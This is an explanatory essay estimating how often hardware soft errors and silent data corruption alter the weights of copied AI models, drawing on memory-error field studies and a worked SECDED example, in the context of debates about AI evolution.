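# Soft errors and silent data corruption as estimates of the mutation rate of copied AI systems

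## What counts as a mutation in a copied AI system

A soft error is a wrong value in computer hardware caused by a brief event, such as a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower striking a memory chip. The event does not damage the chip, which will hold the next value correctly. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong value or result that the hardware does not report, whatever the cause. When people copy an AI system many times, an unnoticed change to the numbers that make up the system is like a mutation in a living thing. It makes one copy differ from its original, and some copying methods pass it on to later copies.

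How often this happens bears on whether digital copies could keep their goals unchanged for immense stretches of time, as some writers hold. A commenter under the LessWrong forum post *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* argued that they could by using error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that damaged data can be rebuilt. The commenter wrote that if a message of N bits is spread over a larger number M, any N intact bits are enough to recover all of it, and that a deep enough code would probably prevent errors until the end of the universe. The post had proposed that replicators tend to keep mutating even where near-perfect copying is possible, but its author agreed that such codes would remove the chance of mutation altogether. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) starts from the similar premise that a model that replicates by copying its file cannot evolve,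 because the copy is exact.

Others think that copying gives natural selection something to act on. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection applies to AI systems as long as earlier generations influence later ones, by copying or otherwise. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warning about AI systems that acquire "the ability to replicate with heritable variation". Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, even attributes the absence of self-replicating alien probes in our solar system to runaway copying errors, which he thinks can occur in any self-replicating system whose parts have finite accuracy.

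Both sides need to know how often a copy comes to differ from its original, and data centers measure parts of that rate. The rate will not settle everything, because developers also change AI systems on purpose, and selection can work on those differences too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, which takes the threat of evolving AI seriously, grants that computers can easily correct bit flips and expects new code to come mostly from computation itself. From here on, "mutation" means only an unintended change in a copy's weights or saved state that hardware causes and that goes uncorrected. This excludes retraining and software bugs. In practice this distinction is hard to make, since Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild* that hardware faults in the training of large models are frequently indistinguishable from software anomalies.

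### The parts of a copy

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training produces the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Developers save them in a file called a checkpoint, from which they can load copies or resume training. To run a copy that can answer requests, serving software reads the checkpoint from disk and loads the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. Large models don't fit in the memory of a single GPU, so one copy is often split across several, each holding part of the weights.

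Everything a working copy holds besides its weights is its running state, including the text it is working on (its context), cached results, and notes it has saved for later. Running state can take up far more space than the weights. *SGLang LoRA deep dive*, a walkthrough of the open-source serving program SGLang, describes a Qwen3 model with about 60 GB of weights spread over four GPUs. Each GPU holds about 14.5 GB of weights and reserves about 105 GB for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If bit flips are spread evenly across memory, a flip on one of these GPUs is about seven times as likely to land in the cache as in the weights. The software normally discards cached results once it no longer needs them. Counting flips across all the memory in use as mutations would overstate the changes to the weights about eightfold.

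Counting running instances can also overstate the number of copies. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background program that keeps one set of weights in GPU memory and lets several instances of the serving software share it. Only that one set is exposed to bit flips, and a flip in it changes every instance at once.

### Faults, errors and the units for counting them

The usual engineering reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as three distinct threats to a system. A fault is the cause of a wrong value, such as a defective circuit or a particle strike, and an error is the wrong value itself. A failure occurs when the error affects the service the user receives. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which activation turns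 a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and the failure of one part may become a fault for the next.

A chip's multiplier circuit may have a flaw that has no effect until a program multiplies a particular pair of numbers and gets a wrong product. If that product reaches a weight or an answer, the system has failed. This one lasting fault can cause thousands of such errors over the chip's life, whereas a particle strike usually causes one error or a small cluster, which rewriting the data removes. Counts of faults and errors can therefore differ by orders of magnitude for the same machines.

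The terms "soft error" and "SDC" overlap, but a soft error is defined by its cause and SDC by going unreported. Error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data, repairs most small soft errors, and those never become SDC. A wrong product from a flawed multiplier is SDC if nothing flags it, but it is not a soft error, because the hardware is damaged or badly made. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, define SDC for AI work as hardware producing incorrect computations "without explicit failure signals". Meta (2025) describes a case in which one wrong computation made rows go missing from the output of a data-processing program.

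Programmers had long relied on processors being "fail-stop", meaning that a processor either works correctly or visibly stops, so chips that compute wrongly surprised them. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju 2021), a paper from Google, reported that some processors make occasional computational errors that the manufacturer's tests did not catch. Here, a defective processor means any CPU, GPU or other chip that sometimes computes wrongly because of a manufacturing flaw or wear.

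The best-known figure about such chips is that roughly one CPU in a thousand in the largest data centers has a defect of this kind. Gizopoulos, writing on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*, warns against reading this as an error rate. The figure counts chips, and nobody outside the companies knows how many wrong results such a chip gives per day. That depends on how often programs use the flawed circuit and on whether the defect is active at the time. Meta reports that engineers had reduced bit flips from soft errors to "one fault per million devices", which is also not a rate, because it gives a proportion of devices without a period of time.

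Reliability engineers have a unit with the time built in. FIT, short for failures in time, is the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Suppose a memory chip has a rate of 100 FIT (an invented figure). A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of failures per chip per year is

100 × 8,760 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000876,

or one failure in about 1,140 years. A data center with 100,000 of these chips should still expect about 88 failures a year. Before using any FIT figure an estimator has to find out what it is per (a bit, a megabit, a chip, a whole server) and what its source took a "failure" to be, because some studies count wrong bits and others count chips that gave trouble at least once.

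### Where hardware can change a copy

Hardware errors can change an AI system's weights or saved state in storage, in memory, during transfer, and during any computation that writes new weights or state.

Checkpoints are stored on disks or solid-state drives for months or years, and their data can slowly decay. The usual defense is a checksum, a short number that software computes from the data and later recomputes to see whether the data have changed.

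While a copy runs, serving software repeatedly reads its weights from memory without writing to them. A flipped bit that the error-correcting memory fails to correct therefore stays in place and enters every later computation that uses that weight until the copy is reloaded.

Transfer includes copying weights from disk to GPU and from one machine to another. It used to mean reading a file. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a method for models still in training, in which each training chip sends its share of a trillion weights over the network directly into the memory of the serving copies. This method uses no checkpoint file, so the received weights can't be compared with a stored copy unless somebody also saves one.

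Computation is the least obvious of the four. Ordinary use only reads the weights, so a wrong multiplication while the model answers a question doesn't change them. An error during training can, because every training step computes new values for the weights and writes them over the old ones. An error during loading can too, because loading involves arithmetic as well as copying. The developers of the serving program vLLM (2026) list operations that a weight array must undergo when it arrives at a serving process, beginning with fusing, which joins separate arrays into one. Many operators also quantize the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits to save space. The weights in GPU memory then differ from those in the file even when nothing has gone wrong. If a defective processor rounds some of them wrongly during loading, it produces a mutation, even if every disk and cable worked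 correctly.

The argument from error-correcting codes is weakest for errors in computation. A storage code protects data only after they are encoded, so it gives no protection against errors made before then. If a processor computes a wrong weight and stores it, the memory adds check bits that match the wrong number and preserves it. Even for stored data, codes do not reduce the chance of mutation to zero, because enough bit flips in one place can defeat any code of fixed size.

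### Changes that copies inherit

Biologists distinguish the cells of the body from germ cells, which are the eggs and sperm and the cells that produce them. Sunlight may alter the DNA of a skin cell. That change may give the person cancer, but it ends when the person dies. A change in a germ cell can pass to a child and to the child's descendants, so in animals like us only changes in germ cells matter for evolution.

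When operators load every working copy from a checkpoint, the checkpoint is like the germ cells and the working copy is like the body. A flipped bit in a working copy's memory may distort its answers for weeks, but the flip disappears when the operator restarts the copy and the software reloads the clean file. The flip is a mutation of that copy, but no other copy inherits it. If a bit flips in the checkpoint file, every copy loaded from the file afterward inherits the flip.

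An engineer can easily copy a running model from GPU memory, and any uncorrected bit flip in its weights goes into the new copy. A plant grown from a cutting likewise inherits whatever mutations the branch had picked up, whereas an animal does not pass on mutations in its skin cells to its offspring. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) presents a method for starting a new serving instance by pulling the weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running. For DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, this cut loading time from several minutes to seconds and saved about 600 GB of local storage. *Cloudburst*, an engineer's account of speeding up SGLang, describes software that saves a snapshot of a running copy's GPU memory and restores new copies from it, without going back to the original weight files.

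Even a restart may fail to clear a flip. Restarting a computer ordinarily clears a soft error by filling the memory with fresh data, but the program in *Fast Engine Recovery* avoids this refilling by keeping the weights in GPU memory while the serving software restarts. For a model with a trillion weights, it reduced loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63. The restarted software uses the same weights as before, including any flip among them. An operator may well mix these methods with ordinary loading. The SGLang documentation offers both, and recommends loading from disk where operators want to add new instances from the same checkpoint. Nobody can therefore tell from the hardware alone whether a given flip will be inherited, so an estimate of the mutation rate also requires knowing how the operator makes copies.

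Hardware errors can also cause mutations through a system's outputs. A wrong answer doesn't change the weights, and in most uses it has no further effect on the system. But many AI systems now work as agents that keep notes between sessions. If a hardware error garbles a sentence and the agent saves it in its notes, the saved state has changed, and any later copy that starts from those notes inherits the change. This fits the definition of a mutation, but reloading a clean checkpoint would not remove it, so someone would have to find the altered note.

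One of Hintze's experiments shows a very clear separation between weights and output. Each tiny model had 10,761 weights and wrote a string of text, which the computer ran as a program. The program copied the model's weights, altered a few at random and saved the result as the child. A misprint in the string could spoil the building of that one child, but the string was not inherited, because the child wrote its own from the weights it had received. The mutations were deliberate random noise, not hardware errors, but the same rule of inheritance applies when an operator copies a running model and discards its outputs.

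### An estimating formula

Let a generation be one act of copying plus the time the copy runs before someone copies or discards it. The per-copy mutation rate, U, is the probability that a copy acquires at least one mutation in one generation. An estimator can build it up from the four paths (storage, memory, transfer and computation) with

U = 1 − exp(−Σ rᵢ × hᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)).

Here rᵢ is the raw error rate on path i, in errors per hour, across all the hardware that one copy uses. The hours of exposure per generation are hᵢ, and cᵢ is the share of errors that are caught and repaired. The product rᵢ × hᵢ is the expected number of raw errors on the path, and multiplying it by (1 − cᵢ) gives the expected number left unrepaired. The sum over all paths, λ, is the expected number of mutations per generation. If errors occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives exp(−λ) as the chance of no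 mutations, so the chance of at least one is U = 1 − exp(−λ). U is nearly equal to λ when λ is small, but when λ is 3, U is 0.95.

Using invented figures for memory alone, suppose r is 0.0001 errors per hour over all the memory that holds the weights, the copy runs for 1,000 hours, and error correction repairs 99% of errors. Then λ = 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.001, and U is almost exactly one in a thousand. If error correction repairs 99.9%, U falls to one in ten thousand. Because this small change in c changes U by a factor of ten, anyone estimating U needs a good figure for the share of errors that go unrepaired.

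Published rates are usually per bit or per chip, so they have to be converted to a rate "over all the hardware that one copy uses". Similarly, the effect of a per-weight rate depends on the number of weights. Hintze set mutation rates between 3 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per weight, which gave a child with 10,761 weights between about a 3% and a 66% chance of differing from its parent in at least one weight. At the highest rate, most of the populations died out, and twelve of the hundred survived by evolving a program that no longer altered the weights. Even at the lowest rate, each copy of a model with a trillion weights would have about three million altered weights.

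The formula fits transfer and computation less neatly than it fits memory. Engineers tend to report transfer errors per bit moved, so it is simpler to replace r × h with the expected number of errors per transfer. For computation, r should count only wrong results that end up in weights or saved state, which excludes most of what a serving copy computes. The assumption of independence also fails for some hardware, especially defective processors, and the totals calculated later have to allow for that.

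### Master copying and chain copying

Whether mutations accumulate depends on the source of each copy. Operators can make every copy from one preserved original (master copying) or make each copy from the previous one (chain copying). Let U be 0.001, as in the invented example, counting only mutations present when operators make the next copy.

Under master copying the thousandth copy has the same chance of a mutation as the first, 0.001, since nothing that happened to the other 999 reaches it. Under chain copying, the line is still unchanged after k generations only if every single generation passed without a mutation, which has probability (1 − U)^k. The chance that the latest copy carries at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − U)^k. (This ignores the possibility that a later flip exactly reverses an earlier one, which is negligible in a file of many billions of bits.)

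| Generations, k | Master copying: chance that the latest copy has a mutation | Chain copying: the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% |

The 63% for a thousand generations is the chance that the newest copy in the chain is altered, along with everything later copied from it. If an operator instead makes a thousand copies directly from one master, the chance that at least one has a mutation is also 63%, by the same arithmetic, but the expected number of altered copies is one, and the other 999 or so match the master. "Errors are almost certain across a large fleet" can therefore be true even when each copy is very unlikely to have one.

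Master copying keeps the rate at U only while the master stays clean. The master remains exposed to errors in storage between generations, so its hours of exposure count from the day someone last verified or repaired it, and any mutation in it passes to all later copies. Chains are often short. An operator might start ten instances in an afternoon, each copied from the one before, and load the next day's instances from the checkpoint. Because k counts the generations since the last load from a clean checkpoint, it never exceeds ten in that case, however many years the service runs.

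## Finding the raw rate of bit flips in memory

Using the formula for U first requires an estimate of r, the raw error rate. For memory, this is the rate at which stored bits change before any error correction acts on them. Published figures differ by a factor of millions. Some of that spread comes from the hardware, its age and its location, but most comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

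### From cosmic ray to flipped bit

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly protons, that reach Earth from space. When one strikes the nucleus of an atom high in the atmosphere, the collision throws out more particles, which strike other nuclei in a cascade called an air shower. The original particle rarely reaches the ground, but some of its products do. At sea level, about 95% of the particles that can cause soft errors are energetic neutrons. In New York City, the usual reference point, about 14 of these neutrons pass through each square centimeter every hour.

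A neutron has no electric charge, so it does nothing to a chip unless it hits a nucleus, and most neutrons pass straight through. When one hits a silicon nucleus, the nucleus recoils or breaks up, and the charged fragments free electrons along their paths. Electric fields in the chip sweep some of this charge into the part of a circuit that stores a bit. If a memory cell collects more than a threshold called its critical charge, its bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

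Alpha particles can also flip bits, but they come from radioactive material in the chip's packaging rather than from an air shower. An alpha particle is a helium nucleus emitted by a decaying atom, and the packaging contains traces of uranium and thorium. Because the particle is charged, it frees electrons all along its path without having to hit a nucleus. Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so an alpha particle with 5 million electronvolts frees about 1.4 million electrons over roughly a fortieth of a millimeter. Soft errors first became widely known in the 1970s, when the ceramic packages of early memory chips were found to be too radioactive. Reliable chips now need packaging that emits fewer than 0.001 alpha particles per square centimeter per hour, compared with 0.1 to 10 for the sole of a typical shoe.

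Slow neutrons once added to the rate of bit flips. Manufacturers used boron-10 in an insulating layer of the chip, where it readily captured slow neutrons and emitted alpha particles. They had largely removed that layer by the time circuit features shrank to 150 nanometers.

### Kinds of memory and generations of chips

A running model's weights sit in DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Servers hold DRAM on plug-in modules called DIMMs. AI GPUs have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. Processors also contain SRAM, which is faster and holds each bit in a small loop of transistors. SRAM takes up more space per bit, so processors use it for caches and other short-term storage, where a given weight spends little time.

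Logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, store nothing between steps. A particle strike on one produces a false pulse that lasts a fraction of a nanosecond. Many of these strikes cause no error, because the pulse has an effect only if a storage element captures it at that moment.

Smaller circuits have a lower critical charge, which makes each one easier to upset, but each is also a smaller target. In DRAM, the error rate per bit has fallen greatly. IBM estimated in 1996 that a desktop computer would have one error a month for every 256 megabytes of memory. At that rate, a trillion 8-bit weights would have about five errors an hour, whereas the DDR4 measurements described below imply one transient fault in more than four years for the same weights. The rate also varies between chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists particle type and energy, device geometry, manufacturing process,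 shielding and operating voltage as factors that affect a chip's susceptibility.

### Altitude and latitude

The atmosphere absorbs air showers, so the neutron flux grows by a factor of about 2.2 for each 1,000 meters of altitude. Computers in aircraft can have more than 300 times the sea-level rate of upsets. Enough rock overhead reduces the flux to nearly zero. Earth's magnetic field deflects more of the incoming particles near the equator, so the sea-level flux there is roughly half that at high latitudes. The sunspot cycle changes the flux in New York by only about 7% either way.

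Alpha particles from packaging don't depend on location, so researchers can find out how much cosmic rays contribute by comparing similar machines at different altitudes. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) compared the supercomputers Hopper, at 43 feet in Oakland, California, and Cielo, at 7,320 feet in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Both had DDR3 memory (a generation of DRAM from around 2010) from the same three vendors. The neutron flux at Cielo was about six times that at Hopper.

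If neutrons had caused all the transient faults, meaning those that pass without leaving damage, Cielo's rate would also have been about six times Hopper's. It was 2.92 times as high for vendor A's chips, 1.71 times for vendor B's and 0.88 times for vendor C's. If neutrons caused a share f of Hopper's transient faults and nothing else differed between the machines, the ratio should be 1 + 5.1f. That makes f about 38% for vendor A, 14% for vendor B and zero for vendor C. The figure for vendor A is uncertain, because Hopper ran that vendor's chips for just under a billion hours in total and its most common transient fault occurred only about 18 times. Still, most transient faults in DRAM near sea level seem to have some cause other than cosmic rays. One possible cause is row hammer, in which repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the row beside it. Sridharan and colleagues found a few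 faults on Hopper with a similar pattern but could not confirm the cause.

### Beam tests on the ground and for orbit

Natural strikes are so rare that nobody can test one chip by waiting for them. Engineers put the chip in a particle beam instead, count the errors and divide by the number of particles that passed through each square centimeter. The result is the chip's cross-section, σ, which is an area. One can picture it as a target on the chip that produces an error whenever a particle hits it. Multiplying it by the natural flux, φ, gives the expected rate:

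errors per hour = σ × φ.

Sridharan and colleagues compared Hopper's logs with predictions from beam and alpha-source tests of the same kind of SRAM cell. In four parts of the processors' caches, the rate per bit in normal use was between 1.03 and 1.21 times the prediction, so known particles explain most faults in SRAM. The altitude comparison can't show whether the same is true of DRAM, because packaging emits alpha particles at the same rate at any altitude.

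Google has tested its AI chips under radiation for Project Suncatcher, its plan for data centers on satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes running one of these chips, a TPU, in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons that covered both the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Silent errors occurred once per 14.4 to 20 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), depending on the program. HBM errors too large for the memory's error correction occurred once per 44 rad, averaged over 203 cases, and crashes occurred about once per 5,000 rad.

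*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the dose in the planned orbit at about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. Radiation-hardened chips would lower the error rate, but they are expensive and several manufacturing generations behind. If protons deliver the whole dose, an ordinary TPU in orbit can be expected to have 7.5 to 10 silent errors a year, three or four uncorrectable HBM errors a year, and a crash about every 33 years. The silent errors in this test were wrong program results, most of which don't alter any weights.

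The same test gives a rough figure for the ground. One rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimeter, so the cross-section for uncorrectable HBM errors is

σ = 1 / (44 × 7,900,000) ≈ 0.0000000029 square centimeters.

With 14 neutrons per square centimeter per hour, that comes to about 40 FIT per chip, or one such error every 2,800 years. Silent errors come to roughly 90 to 120 FIT, or about one every thousand years. These estimates assume a neutron at sea level is as harmful as a proton in the beam, so they could easily be off by a factor of a few.

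Google's team could not measure r in the test. The HBM's firmware reports corrected single-bit errors only above a threshold that the vendor sets and users cannot change, so the team had no reliable count of them. Estimating the raw rate therefore requires logs from working machines.

### Google's count, and what it counted

The most famous of these logs come from Google. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, by Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, covered most of the company's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. The machines used DDR1 and DDR2 DIMMs of 1 to 4 gigabytes. Each machine recorded its memory errors, and a central system collected the records every ten minutes. The field rate was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit, orders of magnitude higher than earlier estimates, which had come mostly from laboratory tests.

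The errors were spread very unevenly across DIMMs. In a given year, 8.2% of DIMMs had at least one correctable error. The average over all DIMMs, including those with no errors, was 3,751 errors a year, while the median among affected DIMMs was 64. On every platform, the worst fifth of the DIMMs with errors produced more than 94% of all errors, and on two platforms they produced more than 99.6%.

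Particle strikes would not concentrate in this way, since a DIMM that has just been hit is no more likely than its neighbor to be hit next. But in more than 85% of cases, a DIMM that had one error had another within the same month. Error rates also rose with workload, even on platforms with a scrubber, which is hardware that steadily reads through all of memory and corrects the errors it finds. A scrubber should find soft errors just as often on an idle machine as on a busy one. Schroeder and colleagues could not reliably tell whether an individual error was soft or came from damage, but they concluded that damage was the dominant cause. People who quote their figure as the rate of cosmic-ray bit flips are contradicting that conclusion.

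A single bad cell can produce an enormous error count because the machine may log an error each time a program reads the cell. The count also depends on the logging software. Sridharan and colleagues explain that a typical processor of the time had a register that could hold one corrected error at a time, and it discarded any others until the operating system read the register, usually every few seconds. If the operating system reads it every five seconds, one bad cell in constant use can add as many as 17,280 errors a day to the log, while millions more may go unlogged.

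Sridharan and colleagues counted faults instead of logged errors. The chance of two separate faults on the same DRAM chip was negligible, so they treated all the errors from one chip as the result of a single fault, dated to the first error. If errors continued after the scrubber had corrected the data, they classed the fault as permanent. Their data covered 45 billion chip-hours. Hopper had 25 FIT per chip and Cielo had 40, so Hopper's memory was more reliable. Counting logged errors made Hopper look four times worse than Cielo.

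Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, prefer to count errors rather than faults. They argue that a running system has to deal with every error, whatever the underlying fault. This works for planning repairs and restarts, but it overcounts mutations, because a faulty memory cell changes the weight stored there only once, however often the software reads it.

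### Two estimates for the same weights

The choice has a huge effect. Take a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each, or 8 million megabits. Google's lower figure gives

25,000 × 8,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 200 errors per hour,

and the upper figure gives 560. At that rate, without error correction, a copy that ran for a month would seem to pick up between about 140,000 and 400,000 altered weights.

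For the other estimate, newer memory is available. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in a corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, give fault rates for chips from two vendors. DDR4 is the generation after DDR3. The vendors' chips had 72 and 96 FIT, and about 39% and 28% of those faults were likely transient. This leaves 27 or 28 FIT per chip for passing faults from either vendor. The capacity of the chips matters here, and 8 gigabits is a common size for DDR4. A trillion weights would fill about 930 chips of that size, so

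930 × 28 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000026 faults per hour,

or one in about 4.4 years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of between 8 million and 22 million. Better memory explains little of this difference. On Hopper, about 45% of faults were transient, which is about 11 FIT per chip, and each chip held 1 gigabit of data. A trillion weights in that older memory would have one transient fault in about 1.4 years, only three times as often as in DDR4. The remaining factor of millions comes mainly from logging the same broken cells repeatedly. Google's data give a far lower rate if one counts affected modules instead of errors. The weights would fill 1,000 DIMMs of 1 gigabyte or 500 of 2 gigabytes. If 8.2% of modules are affected each year, there would be a newly affected module every four to nine days.

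Leaving out lasting faults would make the estimate too low, since they can change weights too. A cell stuck at 1 corrupts a weight whose bit there should be 0, which for random bits happens half the time. The fault also stays in the machine after a reload, so it can corrupt whichever weight the software loads into that cell next, in every copy that runs there. Counting each DDR4 fault once, whether passing or lasting, gives one fault about every 1.3 to 1.7 years for the trillion weights.

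A fault can also cover more than one bit. About 77% of the DDR4 faults affected a single bit, and the others affected several, sometimes a whole row, column or chip. Beigi and colleagues published their correction because a bug had made errors in one column look like errors in two, so they had misclassified some single-bit faults as larger ones. The chance that a copy has any mutation at all depends on the number of faults, but estimating how many weights change also requires knowing how large the faults are.

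The rate of permanent faults also changes with the age of the memory. On Hopper it fell during the study, while the rate of transient faults stayed about the same. Memory from one of the two DDR4 vendors failed often at first and then at a lower, steady rate. Permanent fault rates taken from the logs of newly installed machines will therefore be too high for later years.

The raw rate is harder to observe in DDR5, the next generation of memory. DDR5 chips correct single-bit errors themselves, so the flips they repair no longer appear in a server's logs. Beigi and colleagues link this on-chip correction to the industry expecting more single-bit faults as cells shrink.

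### GPU memory

Large models mostly run from the HBM on GPUs, so server DIMMs are only a stand-in. HBM may well be less reliable. In a field study of HBM errors, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that stacking brings more severe reliability problems, because HBM has the usual faults of DRAM and some new ones.

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines logs from three supercomputers with a total of 10,693 GPUs, nearly all of them NVIDIA A100s. The largest machine, Perlmutter, logged 7,010,888 single-bit errors in 45.79 million GPU-hours. These errors came from 344 of its 7,604 GPUs, an average of about 20,000 per affected GPU. One day in August 2023 accounted for a fifth of the total.

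Perlmutter's GPUs have about 46 gigabytes of memory on average, so a trillion 8-bit weights would fill about 22 of them. Dividing the logged errors by the GPU-hours gives about 3.4 errors an hour across those 22 GPUs. Counting each affected GPU only once gives one fault in about eight months. Google's problem thus recurs in the newer hardware on a smaller scale. The fault rate is roughly twice that of DDR4 for the same amount of memory, which fits what Wu and colleagues say about HBM, although a GPU with two separate faults would count only once.

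The miscount also affects comparisons between machines. Zhu and colleagues warn that error rates on different clusters can vary by more than three orders of magnitude. Their main example is double-bit errors, which were about 2,556 times as frequent per GPU on the Polaris machine as on Delta. But they also recorded error events, which are occasions when the count rose by any amount. Delta had 2 double-bit events in 7.32 million GPU-hours and Polaris had 44 in 14.66 million. Polaris's event rate was therefore about 11 times Delta's, and even that ratio is very uncertain because Delta had only two events. Event counts also depend on how often the software checks for new errors. Delta's checked every minute and Perlmutter's every hour, so one bad hour could produce 60 single-bit events from a GPU on Delta and only one on Perlmutter.

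One GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 uncontained memory errors that Cui, Ranjan and colleagues found on Delta, and only three other GPUs had any. An uncontained error is an uncorrectable error whose effects the GPU failed to confine to the program using the bad memory. The researchers had already merged identical log lines that came within five seconds of each other. Most of the errors occurred during the testing phase, before normal operation began.

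A later study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), left that phase out. It compared Delta's A100s with its newer H100s during normal operation, and counted only 11 uncontained errors on the A100s. An A100 had an uncorrectable memory error of any kind once every 283,271 hours on average, and an H100 once every 88,768 hours. Most of this difference comes from capacity, as the H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, errors were about a third more frequent on the H100s, but the study counted only 34 of these errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

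These are not raw rates, because the system logs that the study used leave out individual single-bit errors, but they do show what kind of fault is typical. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 cases were repeated single-bit errors at the same address, which the driver treats as uncorrectable. Random strikes would almost never hit the same address twice, so these cells were probably failing. The beam test of Google's TPU also suggests that random strikes were not the main cause. It implied about 40 FIT per chip from neutrons at sea level, while Delta's rates come to about 3,500 FIT for an A100 and 11,300 for an H100. The chips and their memory differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 90 or more.

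The table gives each count for a trillion 8-bit weights.

| Memory | What the estimator counts | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google servers, 2006–2008 (Schroeder and colleagues) | Every logged error | 200 to 560 an hour |
| The same | Each affected DIMM once a year | One in 4 to 9 days |
| DDR3, Hopper (Sridharan and colleagues) | Every fault | One in 7 months |
| The same | Transient faults only | One in 1.4 years |
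| DDR4 (Beigi and colleagues) | Every fault | One in 1.3 to 1.7 years |
| The same | Likely transient faults only | One in 4 to 5 years |
| A100 HBM, Perlmutter (Zhu and colleagues) | Every logged single-bit error | 3.4 an hour |
| The same | Each affected GPU once | One in 8 months |

Fault counts for DDR4 and HBM give an r for the memory path of between about 0.00003 and 0.0002 per hour. The figure of 0.0001 invented for the earlier example falls within that range. The upper end fits a model on GPUs better because it comes from GPU memory and includes lasting faults.

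### Figures without a denominator

Meta's widely repeated figure for soft errors, "one fault per million devices", can't be used to estimate r, or even to check an estimate, because it has no time period and a "device" could be a memory chip, a processor or a whole server. The rate would be 0.11 FIT per device if the period were a year, 42 FIT if it were a day and 1,000 FIT if it were an hour. The measured rate of transient faults in a DDR4 chip, 27 or 28 FIT, lies between the rates for a year and a day.

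The other figure is that soft errors rose from one failure a year in chips with 65-nanometer features to one every 1.5 hours at 16 nanometers. Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, repeats it and cites a Meta blog post and an industry white paper, but does not say how much hardware the rates apply to. They can't apply to a single processor, because a cluster of 10,000 processors that each failed every 1.5 hours would have almost two failures a second, and nobody could train a model on it. The figure must describe some larger system, which may have grown between the two chip generations. Without the system's size, nobody can work out the rate per bit from the 5,840-fold increase, so an estimator should leave it out.

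Bit flips reach the software on ordinary consumer machines, most of which lack error-correcting memory. An experiment presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2011 detected them through misdirected internet requests. One flipped bit can turn a letter in a stored internet address into another, such as "n" into "o". The experiment used bitsquatting, which means registering an address one bit away from a popular one to receive requests from machines whose memory has altered the name. It recorded up to 3,434 such requests in a day. Many of the flips probably came from faulty hardware and only some from particle strikes. Nobody knows how many machines could have sent such a request or how much memory was at risk, and one faulty phone could have sent the same wrong request repeatedly.

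## Working out what error-correcting memory lets through

Fault counts for DDR4 and GPU memory imply a raw rate, r, of between 0.00003 and 0.0002 per hour for a trillion 8-bit weights. The formula for U also includes c, the share of errors that the hardware repairs. For memory, c depends on the error-correcting code and on how many bits go wrong together. The common codes repair any single wrong bit, so nearly all the errors that get past them come from faults that change several bits at once.

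### A code small enough to work by hand

The most common scheme is SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection. A toy version protects four data bits with four check bits. Number the positions in the stored word from 1 to 8 and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each of which makes the number of 1s even within its own group:

- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
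- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Each position's number is the sum of its groups' numbers, so position 6 belongs to groups 2 and 4. The last check bit, in position 8, makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For the data 1011, the stored word is 01100110.

On every read, a circuit called the decoder counts the 1s again.

| Positions that flipped | Word as read | Groups with an odd count | Whole word | Decoder's action |
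|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 2 + 4 = 6, which restores the data |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2, which gives the data 0000 |

A single flip makes the whole word odd, and the numbers of the odd groups add up to the flipped bit's position. Two flips leave the whole word even but make at least one group odd, which no single flip can do, so the decoder knows that two bits are wrong but not which two. Three flips make the whole word odd, and the decoder treats them as a single flip. In the last row, it flips a bit that was correct and produces a valid word for different data. The program receives three wrong data bits, and the log records a successful repair.

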